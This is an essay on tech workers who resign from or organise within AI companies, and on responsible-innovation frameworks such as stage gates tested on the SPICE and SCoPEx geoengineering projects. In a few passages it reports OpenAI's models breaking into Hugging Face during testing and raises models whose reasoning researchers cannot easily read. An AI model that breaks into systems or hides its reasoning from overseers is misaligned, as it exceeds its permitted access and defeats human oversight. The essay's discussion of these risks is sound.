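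Benjamin's question about consent applies to employees too. Liguori told Breese that she knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined Google. At that time, the company's published AI principles still ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Transformer reports that Google removed those prohibitions in February 2025, so even the commitments she could have known about when she joined later changed.

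She spoke out even though Google's employment terms include a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. She told Breese that she had been ready to lose her job, but that the prospect of Google suing her was different. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticise it after leaving.

### Human choices and rogue models

Liguori left in the same season as several researchers who feared extinction, but she thinks their warnings misdirect attention. In Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026), she says that a focus on what models can do, and on agents "going rogue", distracts from "a specific human choice", which is to integrate AI into military and other systems without regulation or red lines. Some refusers go further and dismiss extinction warnings as marketing, but her argument would hold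 even if every warning were sincere.

The disagreement is deep enough that solving alignment would remove the main reason for the other resignation but not for Liguori's. If the user is an army that she believes is committing crimes, a more obedient model makes things worse by her standards. Conversely, a company could cancel all its military contracts and still build a system that nobody can control.

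Liguori's contrast between rogue models and human choices is less convincing when applied to actual incidents. The Hugging Face attack involved both, since OpenAI's agents broke in after its staff had missed earlier warnings. A person can both worry about the model's behaviour and blame the managers. But public attention is limited, and she may be right that a frightening story about machines makes it easier to overlook a signed contract.

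The two groups overlap more than one would expect from their arguments. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left DeepMind in early October, told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate both for military uses of AI and for safely developing superintelligence, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*. Liguori wrote in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society is "a terrible idea", and most of the people who resigned over extinction risk would agree. Coxon's complaint that private companies shouldn't decide alone is also about power. Both groups could support a demand to slow down, but they would disagree about when it was safe to speed up again.

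### Privilege, influence and numbers

Critics often say that refusal is a privilege of people with secure jobs. A tenured professor can ban chatbots from her seminar with little risk to her career, while a graduate student who avoids them may fall behind rivals who don't. The survey of scientists is loosely consistent with this, since student research assistants used generative AI most, but inexperience could explain their use as well as insecurity could.

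Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, describe the student's position from their own experience. One assignment in an introductory data science course had them predict insurance risk from medical records, after deleting the people whose data looked abnormal. They recognised themselves among the kinds of people they were deleting. A program graded the work, so they had nobody to argue with and did as the assignment required. The testimony of three people can't show how common such pressure is, but it explains why someone might object to a practice and carry it out anyway.

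One reply is that many refusers have had little security. The framework knitters were poor, and the blind job seekers were looking for work in a country where about 55 percent of blind and low-vision people don't have a job. These examples show only that insecure people do refuse, and refusing can hurt them badly. An applicant who avoids an employer's screening software probably also loses the chance of that job.

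Raman and colleagues recommend collective action because it makes resisting less risky and less isolating. Paul reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that DeepMind staff who sought union recognition in May 2026 demanded an individual right to refuse projects they morally object to. British law already gives doctors a similar right to refuse to take part in abortions. Such a right would let an engineer refuse military work and keep her salary, but it wouldn't have satisfied Liguori, who objected to the company's contracts without working on them.

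Another objection is that people who won't use a technology lose their influence over it, because they know less about its faults and leave enthusiasts to write the rules. Guest and her colleagues would answer that refusing a product is compatible with studying it, and in their letter they ask universities for more critical research on AI. The objection has more force inside organisations. Baumer and Silberman's questions can stop a bad project only if someone willing to answer "don't build it" takes part in the decision. Liguori told Breese that she saw value in fighting from inside, but she gave it up because of the toll on her and because the company had not changed.

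One person's refusal to use AI changes very little. Suppose a university pays for chatbot access for all 20,000 of its students and staff. A lecturer who never logs in doesn't reduce the bill, and the supplier won't notice. But if the university's senate votes against renewing the contract, the supplier loses the whole account. Guest and her colleagues addressed their letter to employers, who can make that kind of decision. A lecturer may still abstain alone to preserve her skills or keep her conscience clear.

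Liguori similarly decided that her own petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview that HR NEWS quotes. Google made a real concession to the people who left when it decided not to enforce its ban on criticism, but it did not change the military contracts that had prompted them to leave.

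## The case for working inside AI companies

Liguori spent about eight months trying to change Google from inside before she stopped work. Many people who fear AI more than she does have stayed at the companies that build it, and some joined because they were afraid. They expect those companies to build very powerful systems whether or not worried people help. If they are right, the companies' staff will decide how to test the systems, what to do about an alarming result and whom to tell. It would be better if some of those staff took the danger seriously.

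The best-known guidance is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. It sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". The benefits it lists are the chance to reduce AI risk directly, some of the best training and contacts in the field, and high pay and prestige. The drawbacks are the risk of speeding up systems that could do extreme harm, incentives that make it harder to think clearly, and the stress of repeatedly having to ask whether one's job is harmful.

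Some people take these jobs while quite unsure that their work helps. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in an online discussion that the work reduces existential risk on net, but saw around a 25 percent chance that it is "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world". The same researcher thought capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad.

Those odds can justify the job if the possible harm isn't too large. Let p be the chance that the work helps, B the good it does if it helps, and H the harm it does if it doesn't. The job is a good bet when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. With p at 75 percent, H has to be less than three times B. If the researcher is overconfident and p is really 60 percent, H has to be less than one and a half times B. A fairly small bias in how insiders judge their own work can therefore reverse the answer. (Some people would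 reject the calculation altogether, because they think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives at any odds.)

### How an insider might reduce the risk

The most direct way to reduce risk from inside a company is to do safety research there. A researcher at the company can study a model before its release, use more computing power than a university could afford, and ask the people who trained the model what they did. 80,000 Hours recommends technical safety research, some governance research, work on the policies that decide when a system is safe to release, and information security. It thinks such work can reduce risk even at a company that increases risk overall. The case for security work is the easiest to accept, because preventing the theft of a dangerous model helps whatever one thinks of the company that built it.

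Research is harder to defend, because a respected safety team can make a company look more careful than it is. An insider can limit this by vouching only for what she believes. Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), but he also admitted that it had no plan, which gave people less reason to take comfort from his presence there.

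Insiders can also try to shift budgets and release decisions. A company has to divide its chips between training the next model and studying the current one, and decide whether a bad test result should delay a launch. The people who ran the test are well placed to argue for delay. They also have some bargaining power. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such people. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that companies fear their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", which would also make hiring harder.

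An AI company may not give its safety team the resources it promised. OpenAI publicly promised its superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, but the team reportedly never got it. Several senior members left in the spring of 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Insiders may also overestimate their influence. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, whereas the company said its policy follows what it sees in its own technology. Both accounts could be partly true, and an insider can easily take credit for a decision her bosses would have made anyway. 80,000 Hours says hoping to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining.

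A third route is to inform governments, whose officials often depend on company staff to explain what the newest models can do. July's petition was an attempt at this. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories, so staff could sign without defying their bosses.

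Informing governments takes more courage when the company is lobbying for something else. In the autumn Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law. According to Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, the government could halt a model's training under this law only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin asked Anthropic's staff to object, and he thinks the policy team would probably give way if staff kept up the pressure. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but Wiblin doubts the change will go far enough.

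The fourth argument is that a careful company needs careful people. If every employee who put the risk above 10 percent resigned, colleagues who thought it lower would make the next release decision. Hirschman had the same worry about easy exit. But careful people don't always use their influence to promote caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in the autumn of 2023 for alleged dishonesty, employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He was reinstated, and most of the board members left.

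Finally, an insider can gain skills and later use them elsewhere. Benton and Engels took what they had learned at Anthropic and Google DeepMind to METR. 80,000 Hours considers this experience among the best available, especially early in a career, when an employee adds little to the company and has decades to use what she learns. But it warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in the company she would be judging.

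### Which jobs to avoid

80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. That covers most jobs at these companies, including research and engineering that make models more powerful, and jobs in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations. Coxon's job in pretraining is one of them. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. The Anthropic researcher with the 25 percent doubt could take a job making models more powerful only under that exception.

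80,000 Hours guessed that work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning a finished model, would speed up progress less than building larger models. That part of its guidance is now outdated. Since 2024, companies have got much of their improvement in reasoning and coding from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a researcher can't assume that a job working on this stage is fairly harmless.

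While preparing the first version, published in June 2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* prints their answers. The answers predate the present AI race, but the experts already disagreed widely. By a rough count, four advised against capabilities work by default, four thought it was often worth doing, and three were in between.

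Much of the disagreement was about how much one person adds. One expert noted that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. Safety was a much smaller field, and if it had 300 researchers, one more would enlarge it by 1/300, twenty times as large a share. Another expert replied, in effect, that these averages are misleading because a few exceptional researchers make much of the progress. If so, the advice ought to depend on how good the person is, and the most talented have the strongest reason to avoid capability work.

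The experts also disagreed about how soon to build more capable models. Some safety research is easier with such a model to study, which seems to favour building one soon. An expert who opposed doing so imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence and 10 years with it. If humanity would last only five years after someone built such a system, researchers who waited for it would run out of time. They would have to start now, and anyone speeding up capabilities would leave them less time to finish.

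The most unusual answer came from an expert who cared chiefly about trust between the leading companies. The expert thought a job in capability research could be worth taking if the person honestly persuaded one company that a rival was even 1 percent less likely to betray it. The expert added that people who can't judge whether they are having this effect should stay out of capability research, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

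### Pay, friends and judgement

Nearly all the arguments for staying rely on insiders' own judgement of whether they are doing any good, which their surroundings may distort. One of the anonymous experts noticed that people at companies doing capability work tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected wishful thinking and conformity. Another described someone who joins to learn, makes friends among AI researchers, and ends up calling the risk overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. Shares that vest over several years also make it expensive to leave, and 80,000 Hours says some people stay longer than they think they should for this reason.

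Its own advice has such ties too. It refers readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. It discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hubinger and Marks are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, since both still say the danger is grave. But an insider who still believes in the danger may gradually come to accept the race as a fact of life, which is roughly how Coxon describes his former colleagues. To guard against such shifts in judgement, 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and intellectual influences outside the company, and enough savings to resign. It also suggests checking the company's promises against its spending, because colleagues who believe in its mission tend to give a flattering account.

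### Staff who bargain together

Managers can ignore or dismiss a lone researcher who objects. Scott Alexander opposes calls for staff to quit, and in November 2026 he proposed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that those who stay should organise. In Hirschman's terms, they would strengthen their voice with a shared threat of exit.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the coalition wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", and that Mishkin urged people who remain in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Alexander says the coalition supports interested employees and is investigating other ways to organise.

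The legal basis would be the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on organising at work. Alexander says it protects "concerted activity", which he defines loosely as two or more workers doing anything that resembles labour activism, even without a recognised union. By his account, a company may not fire them for belonging to a group, talking to other members, planning demands together or striking over working conditions. However, it can hire replacements during a strike and then say the jobs are filled.

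Strikers lose their protection against dismissal if the strike has no connection with the workplace. Alexander thinks many safety demands are connected with it, including whistleblower protection, outside audits and safety team staffing. Demands about self-improving AI also count, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs. He doubts that a court would accept the argument that human extinction harms working conditions, since the legal test is whether the damage falls on the workplace more than on everything else. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, so senior researchers who manage teams may have no protection.

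Alexander thinks scarcity protects researchers better than the law does, because no company wants to fire dozens of people who are nearly impossible to replace. A company may be more willing to fire a few. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the start of October, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" its work requires. Alexander thinks the accusations were probably false. Wiblin says the three received different, weak reasons in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI later referred to a larger breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what it was.

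Employers can also stop tolerating dissent from staff. In *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, Smith interviews JS Tan, a tech worker and organiser, who recalls that Google gave up Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage, after an open letter from staff. Tan says tech companies later began retaliating against people who signed letters, walked out or tried to form unions. AI researchers are scarcer than most of those workers were, but Alexander warns that self-improving AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

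His most original idea is for staff at rival companies to link their demands. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a looped transformer, a model that repeats its internal steps and can do more of its reasoning where researchers can't easily read it. A group of staff objects, and the managers answer that Anthropic will build one first. The group then asks a similar group at Anthropic whether its members would strike if their company tried to build one. If they say yes, each group can refuse the work without giving the other company a lead.

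An agreement like this may be easier for staff than for executives, who fear that a joint slowdown would break competition law. Alexander says negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies. He admits his example may be borderline illegal, especially if it looked like a secret deal between the two chief executives. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could also still build the model. He hopes a deal between two groups would give the rest of the industry, and eventually governments, something to copy.

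Staff might still hesitate to go first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop capability work only if an agreed condition is met. A website would verify where each signatory works, keep the names secret until the condition is met, and publish running totals of signatories at each company without naming the companies. A researcher could learn, without exposing herself to her manager, that 125 people at one company had signed. She could keep the pledge by taking leave, or by coming to work and doing only safety work. The website's operators would have to keep the list from leaking, and everyone would have to agree on whether the condition had been met.

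### Deciding in advance when to leave

An insider should look for evidence that would be more likely if her work weren't helping. Her company overruling its safety team might count, but rapid progress in AI doesn't if she expected it when she joined. Suppose she starts out 75 percent sure that her work helps, and puts the chance of such an overruling in a given year at 20 percent if her work helps and 60 percent if it doesn't. One overruling should lower her confidence to 50 percent (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, against 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15). A second, independent one would lower it to 25 percent, and the job would then be a good bet only if the possible good were more than three times the possible harm.

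Few people keep such accounts, and someone with shares about to vest can always find a reason why the latest case was special. It helps to write the conditions down before they matter. A safety researcher joining a frontier company might choose these:

| What she watches | Condition | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Her own tasks | Over six months, more than half her time goes to making models more capable | Asks to move, and leaves if nothing changes within three months |
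| Resources | Her team gets less than half its promised computing power for two quarters running | Complains in writing, and leaves after a third |
| Releases | The company launches a model over the safety team's written objection and won't give the team its reasons | Leaves |
| Honesty | A manager tells her to hide a serious finding from regulators | Takes legal advice, then leaves |
| Influence | After 18 months, no colleague outside her team can name a decision she changed | Looks for work outside |

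The numbers are illustrative, and another researcher might reasonably choose stricter ones. OpenAI's broken promise to its superalignment team would have triggered the second condition. The last condition requires someone else to confirm that she has influence, because she might only be imagining it. She could give a dated copy of the conditions to two friends who own no shares in AI companies, and agree that she may tighten the conditions whenever she likes but loosen them only with her friends' consent. She also needs enough savings to act on the conditions.

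Fixed conditions for leaving may push a careful person out just when the company most needs one. She might be the only employee able to recognise a dangerous result and warn the authorities. That is a good reason to let her friends grant a short, dated extension for a specific task. She still needs conditions, because without them she can fall into the trap Hirschman described, telling herself every year that she is needed inside as matters get worse.

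She can also tell her managers her conditions. Alexander's contacts point out that people thinking of resigning may have more options than they realise, including threatening to quit unless they get what they want. They recommend first consulting Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. A manager may ignore one person's conditions, but would find it harder to replace twenty researchers who share them.

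## Responsible innovation and when it allows a technology to be stopped

Responsible innovation is a body of research and policy on steering science and technology through foresight, public deliberation and readiness to change course. Some scholars of science policy who favor this approach want funders, regulators and universities to set conditions for whole projects while they are still easy to change, much as a researcher might set her own conditions for leaving. They think building a technology or refusing it is a false choice, because most technologies could take several forms and institutions can influence which one.

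### Collingridge's dilemma

Responsible innovation starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but people could not have foreseen the smog and suburbs that cars would bring. By 1970 these effects were obvious, but people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they would drive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses the politics of this later stage, when interest groups have formed around the technology and obstruct efforts to control it.

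Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars of responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct. He favoured keeping several options open and designing systems that still work reasonably well after an error. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

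Frontier AI has developed in nearly the opposite way, with a few companies training huge models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Existential risk also makes the dilemma worse. In Collingridge's version, people learn about the harm late but are still alive to correct it. Nobody can correct an extinction, so his advice counts against building any system whose worst mistake would be irreversible.

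### The four dimensions

*Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, sets out the best-known version of responsible innovation, which has four dimensions. Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that decides which emergency patients to treat first.

- Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a range of possible futures, without trying to predict which one will happen. The hospital would consider what happens if the software fails, and also what happens if it works so well that managers cut nursing posts.
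- Reflexivity means that people and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives. The buyers might notice that they have treated short waiting times as the only measure of good care.
- Inclusion means bringing new voices into the decision. Patients and nurses would discuss the plan while they could still alter it.
- Responsiveness is the "capacity to change shape or direction" when values or circumstances change. The hospital would be able to redesign the system, delay it or drop it.

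The other three dimensions achieve little without responsiveness. For example, a hospital could hold good meetings with patients and still buy the software it had already chosen, whatever they said.

### The SPICE balloon test

The framework grew partly out of its authors' work on a British project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Cressey, in *Canceled*, describes it as a collaboration between several universities and the firm Marshall Aerospace. Its researchers studied whether spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Such spraying is a form of solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to offset global warming.

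Most of SPICE was desk and laboratory work, but one part was an outdoor test. The team planned to fly a tethered balloon over a disused airfield in Norfolk, pump water up a hose to a height of one kilometre, and spray it out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Matt Watson, the lead scientist, put the amount of water at 150 litres, or two bathfuls. The team wanted to learn how the balloon and its tether would move in the wind. The apparatus was a one-twentieth scale model of a system that might one day carry particles to the stratosphere.

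The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards a technology that could alter the global climate. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the public bodies that funded SPICE, therefore required the test to pass a stage gate, a review that decides whether a project can enter its next stage. Companies use stage gates to drop unpromising products before spending too much on them. An independent panel chaired by Macnaghten met in June 2011 to judge the test against five criteria.

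| What the team had to show | The panel's finding |
|---|---|
| It had identified the test's risks and could keep them acceptable | Satisfied |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Satisfied |
| It had a plan for explaining clearly what the project was and what it was for | More work needed |
| It had described possible applications and effects, and could keep reviewing them | More work needed |
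| It had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought | More work needed |

The panel was satisfied that SPICE's balloon test was safe, but it wanted more work on what the test might lead to. The research councils postponed the test in September 2011, while dozens of campaign groups were asking the government to cancel it, and the SPICE team called it off in May 2012.

Team members explained the cancellation differently. Watson gave three reasons. First, no international agreement governed such research, and he felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though he said many of his colleagues would disagree. Second, someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project began, and most of the team heard the details only a year into it. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* reports that the funding bodies knew about this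 possible conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant. Third, discussing all this properly would take so long that the test would lose its value to the project, so postponing it amounted to cancelling it. Hugh Hunt, the team's engineer at Cambridge, blamed the delay at EPSRC, saying, "We've decided we've had enough of waiting."

The stage gate therefore helped to stop the test mainly by delaying it. The panel never rejected the test, and the public might have allowed it. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013), by Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, reports on workshops in which almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, although very few felt fully comfortable with using the technology on the climate. The rest of the SPICE project continued without the test.

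### SCoPEx, and people who refused to be consulted

Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, later planned to release a small quantity of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. According to *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), this Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind. Harvard appointed an external advisory committee in 2019, several years after the scientists began developing the idea.

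The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment. It would have released no particles, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun-Blocking Test Flight Postponed*. In February the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in Scandinavia, joined Swedish environmental organisations in demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of "risks of catastrophic consequences" from the technology the project was meant to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation, which ran the launch site, then suspended the flight with Harvard's agreement.

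The advisory committee for Harvard's SCoPEx experiment responded by planning "listening-based engagement activities" in Sweden, which the Saami Council didn't want. Geoengineering Monitor's *Sign the Saami Council's petition to stop Harvard's SCoPEx experiment* (2021), a campaigners' appeal, says the Saami did not approve of legitimising the technology's development in their territories or anywhere else. People who think a technology should not exist may see an invitation to discuss how to test it as a trap, because attending would make the eventual test look more legitimate.

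Shaw and Stock write in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard's researchers had suspended the project by August 2023. Keutsch announced its end in March 2024, and Scientific American quotes him as saying it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the advisory committee for a time, thinks oversight began too late. She recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that outsiders saw the committee as an afterthought, or accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project.

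Bedsworth also fears that scientists will learn the wrong lesson. She quotes one of the project's leaders, who said after the Swedish cancellation that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Some people took SCoPEx as proof that nobody can govern small early experiments. A former co-chair of the committee completely disagrees in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering. The committee's members recommend standard rules that apply from the start.

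EPSRC could delay SPICE because it controlled the project's funding. Harvard's research had support from private donors, including Bill Gates, and the decisive refusal came from the owner of a launch site. Neither decision applied to anyone else. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking for permission.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

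With stage gates and committees, people outside a project judge it at intervals. Other scholars have tried to influence design decisions while engineers are making them.

Constructive technology assessment began in the Netherlands in the 1980s. Earlier assessors, such as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, mostly reported to politicians on a technology's likely effects. Johan Schot and Arie Rip, in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997), wanted knowledge of those effects to shape the technology's design. They describe three strategies. A government can force the development of a technology by setting a standard that existing products can't meet, as California did when it required carmakers to sell some cars without exhaust emissions. It can also protect a small trial, such as a town's fleet of electric vehicles, so that users and makers learn from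 each other before the technology has to compete in the market. The third strategy is to create a place where developers and the people affected can negotiate. Rip and his colleagues later used this strategy in Dutch nanotechnology, writing scenarios about devices such as blood-testing chips and discussing them with scientists and firms.

Midstream modulation works on a smaller scale. Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham introduced it in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006). "Upstream" decisions determine which research gets funded, and "downstream" ones determine how people use and regulate the results. Scientists make the midstream decisions during the research, when they choose a material or change an experiment. Fisher spent almost three years in Mahajan's engineering laboratory in Colorado, regularly asking researchers what they were deciding, what they were considering,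 what alternatives they had and what might result. By Fisher's account, the conversations changed some of the choices, including leading one researcher who made carbon nanotubes to try a less hazardous catalyst.

A larger programme then placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries, usually for twelve weeks each. Daan Schuurbiers, in *What Happens in the Lab* (2011), reported on his time in two of them. He distinguished between researchers' reflection on how to meet their existing goals better and reflection on the values and assumptions behind those goals. He found that an outsider's questions could prompt the second kind, although it did not come naturally in daily laboratory work.

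*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) reports a similar difference in interviews with people who work on responsible AI. One participant was concerned with checking the reliability of information used in investigations, while another admitted to "a lot of blind spots" after a career in commercial technology. The people who most visibly questioned the professional framework itself had worked in several settings or had lasting contact with those affected.

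The anthropologist Paul Rabinow joined a large American synthetic biology centre in 2006 to lead its work on ethics and society, and lost that role within about five years. *Designing Human Practices* (2012), which he wrote with Gaymon Bennett, describes how little interest most of the engineers took in that work. Social scientists are guests in a laboratory, so they can easily suggest a safer catalyst but find it harder to suggest that their hosts close the laboratory. None of these experiments seems to have ended with anyone suggesting closure.

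### Can the process end in a refusal?

Critics say that responsible innovation helps institutions carry out what they have already decided. Genus and Stirling argue that it can focus more on how to follow an established path than on which path to choose. The European Union adopted the idea in its research funding but, on their reading, treated innovation as good regardless of what was being invented. Officials then looked for problems that a favoured technology might solve, instead of starting with a problem and comparing solutions. Genus and Stirling add that the important commitments often come before the public is involved, and that the four dimensions of responsible innovation take little account of differences in power.

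The SPICE criteria partly support this. The panel used them to judge whether the team had described the technology's effects and had ways of learning what people thought, but none of them allowed it to decide that solar geoengineering was a bad idea. A team with enough time and skilled communications staff could probably have met the criteria for almost any technology, as long as the test itself was safe and legal.

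In *Innovation for a Steady State* (2016), Stevienna de Saille and Fabien Medvecky noted that policymakers compare responsible innovation with irresponsible innovation and leave out the possibility of not innovating. If stagnation can also be responsible or irresponsible, there are four cases. Irresponsible stagnation might include a drug company abandoning a badly needed antibiotic because the profits are too small. Responsible stagnation means deliberately slowing down, or leaving something undeveloped, because the likely benefits don't justify the harm or the resources.

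De Saille and Medvecky draw on economists who think a rich society could meet its needs without continual growth. They want to stop growth from counting automatically in a project's favour, though they do not want all invention to cease. This change would give a funding panel a reason to reject a project that had passed every safety check. But they do not make clear who would have the authority to declare that a field should stagnate, and governments that rely on growth to pay for pensions have little reason to do so.

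Defenders reply that the original framework already allows for stopping. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten list moratoriums and stage gates among the tools of responsiveness. Molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference. Owen and his co-authors wanted public deliberation to affect the pace of innovation as well as its direction. A process designed always to end in refusal would be no more honest than one designed always to end in approval. As the SPICE workshops showed, members of the public may permit a test that campaigners want to ban.

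This reply answers the charge that responsible innovation rules out refusal in principle, but it doesn't show that institutions will use the power to refuse. Both geoengineering experiments were small and no company's income depended on them, so they were unusually easy to give up.

### Testing the framework on the AI race

Much of the recent work on AI applies the framework in less competitive settings than a race between frontier companies. *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* (2025) builds on it to tie applied research to social needs and legal duties. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adapts it for scientists who use AI. Anticipation becomes monitoring, and reflexivity becomes disclosing how they worked. Inclusion means the rules must not shut out researchers with few resources, and responsiveness means requirements vary with career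 stage and type of use. These rules may be sensible for a university, but they reduce responsiveness from changing a technology's direction to adjusting the requirements on its users.

*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) is closer to the frontier companies' situation. Among other things, it proposes letting outsiders inspect records of a model's training material while the developer can still modify or retrain the model. It claims to narrow Collingridge's dilemma without resolving it, and concedes that conditions on selling a model in one market can't control training worldwide. That gap is more serious for catastrophe than for copyright, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

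A secretive company can manage anticipation more easily than the other three dimensions, because it can imagine disasters in private. The leading companies test models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results, though this did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. They are less inclined to explore futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises leading proponents of AI for treating its arrival as inevitable. If they do, they leave out one of the most important "what if?" questions.

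Reflexivity is possible for individuals. *Scaffolding Geopolitical Reflection Among Tech Workers* (2026) proposes helping people in the industry think about the global effects of their work, but admits that reflexivity alone can't guarantee better technology. Zarkesh's criticism of Anthropic's distrust of its rivals is a good example of reflexivity because it questions the assumption behind the company's whole strategy, though he published it after leaving. Genus and Stirling argue that reflexivity has to be a public practice, and a company makes that difficult when it discourages staff from speaking about extinction.

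The companies do worst on inclusion. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on the result. The participants could influence how the model behaved but not whether Anthropic built a more powerful one. Outside evaluators add another perspective, but they are experts and don't speak for the public. AI researchers rarely raise the subject either. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 0.1 percent of answers to a University College London survey about their greatest worry concerned public participation.

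Even a company that needs public consent can shape public deliberation about its project. In *Balancing anticipatory and deliberative governance in public–private partnerships for responsible innovation*, Larkin, Jaspersen and Pandza (2025) studied how a corporation's established ways of innovating shaped deliberation about Quayside, a planned "smart" district on Toronto's waterfront. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, needed a public agency as its partner there, whereas a company that trains a model on its own chips has no such partner to persuade.

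The evidence on responsiveness is mixed. Anthropic's delay of its next training run showed that a company can change its pace, but the company chose the delay and can choose when to end it. Public deliberation may be too slow. Eleven months passed between the SPICE panel's meeting and the cancellation, long enough for a frontier company to release several models. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls traditional deliberative processes "ill-equipped" for the technology's speed and complexity. Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) goes further, calling responsible innovation "structurally outmatched" in a discussion of the scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, by Kokotajlo and others, AI systems rapidly improve themselves and companies guard their breakthroughs.

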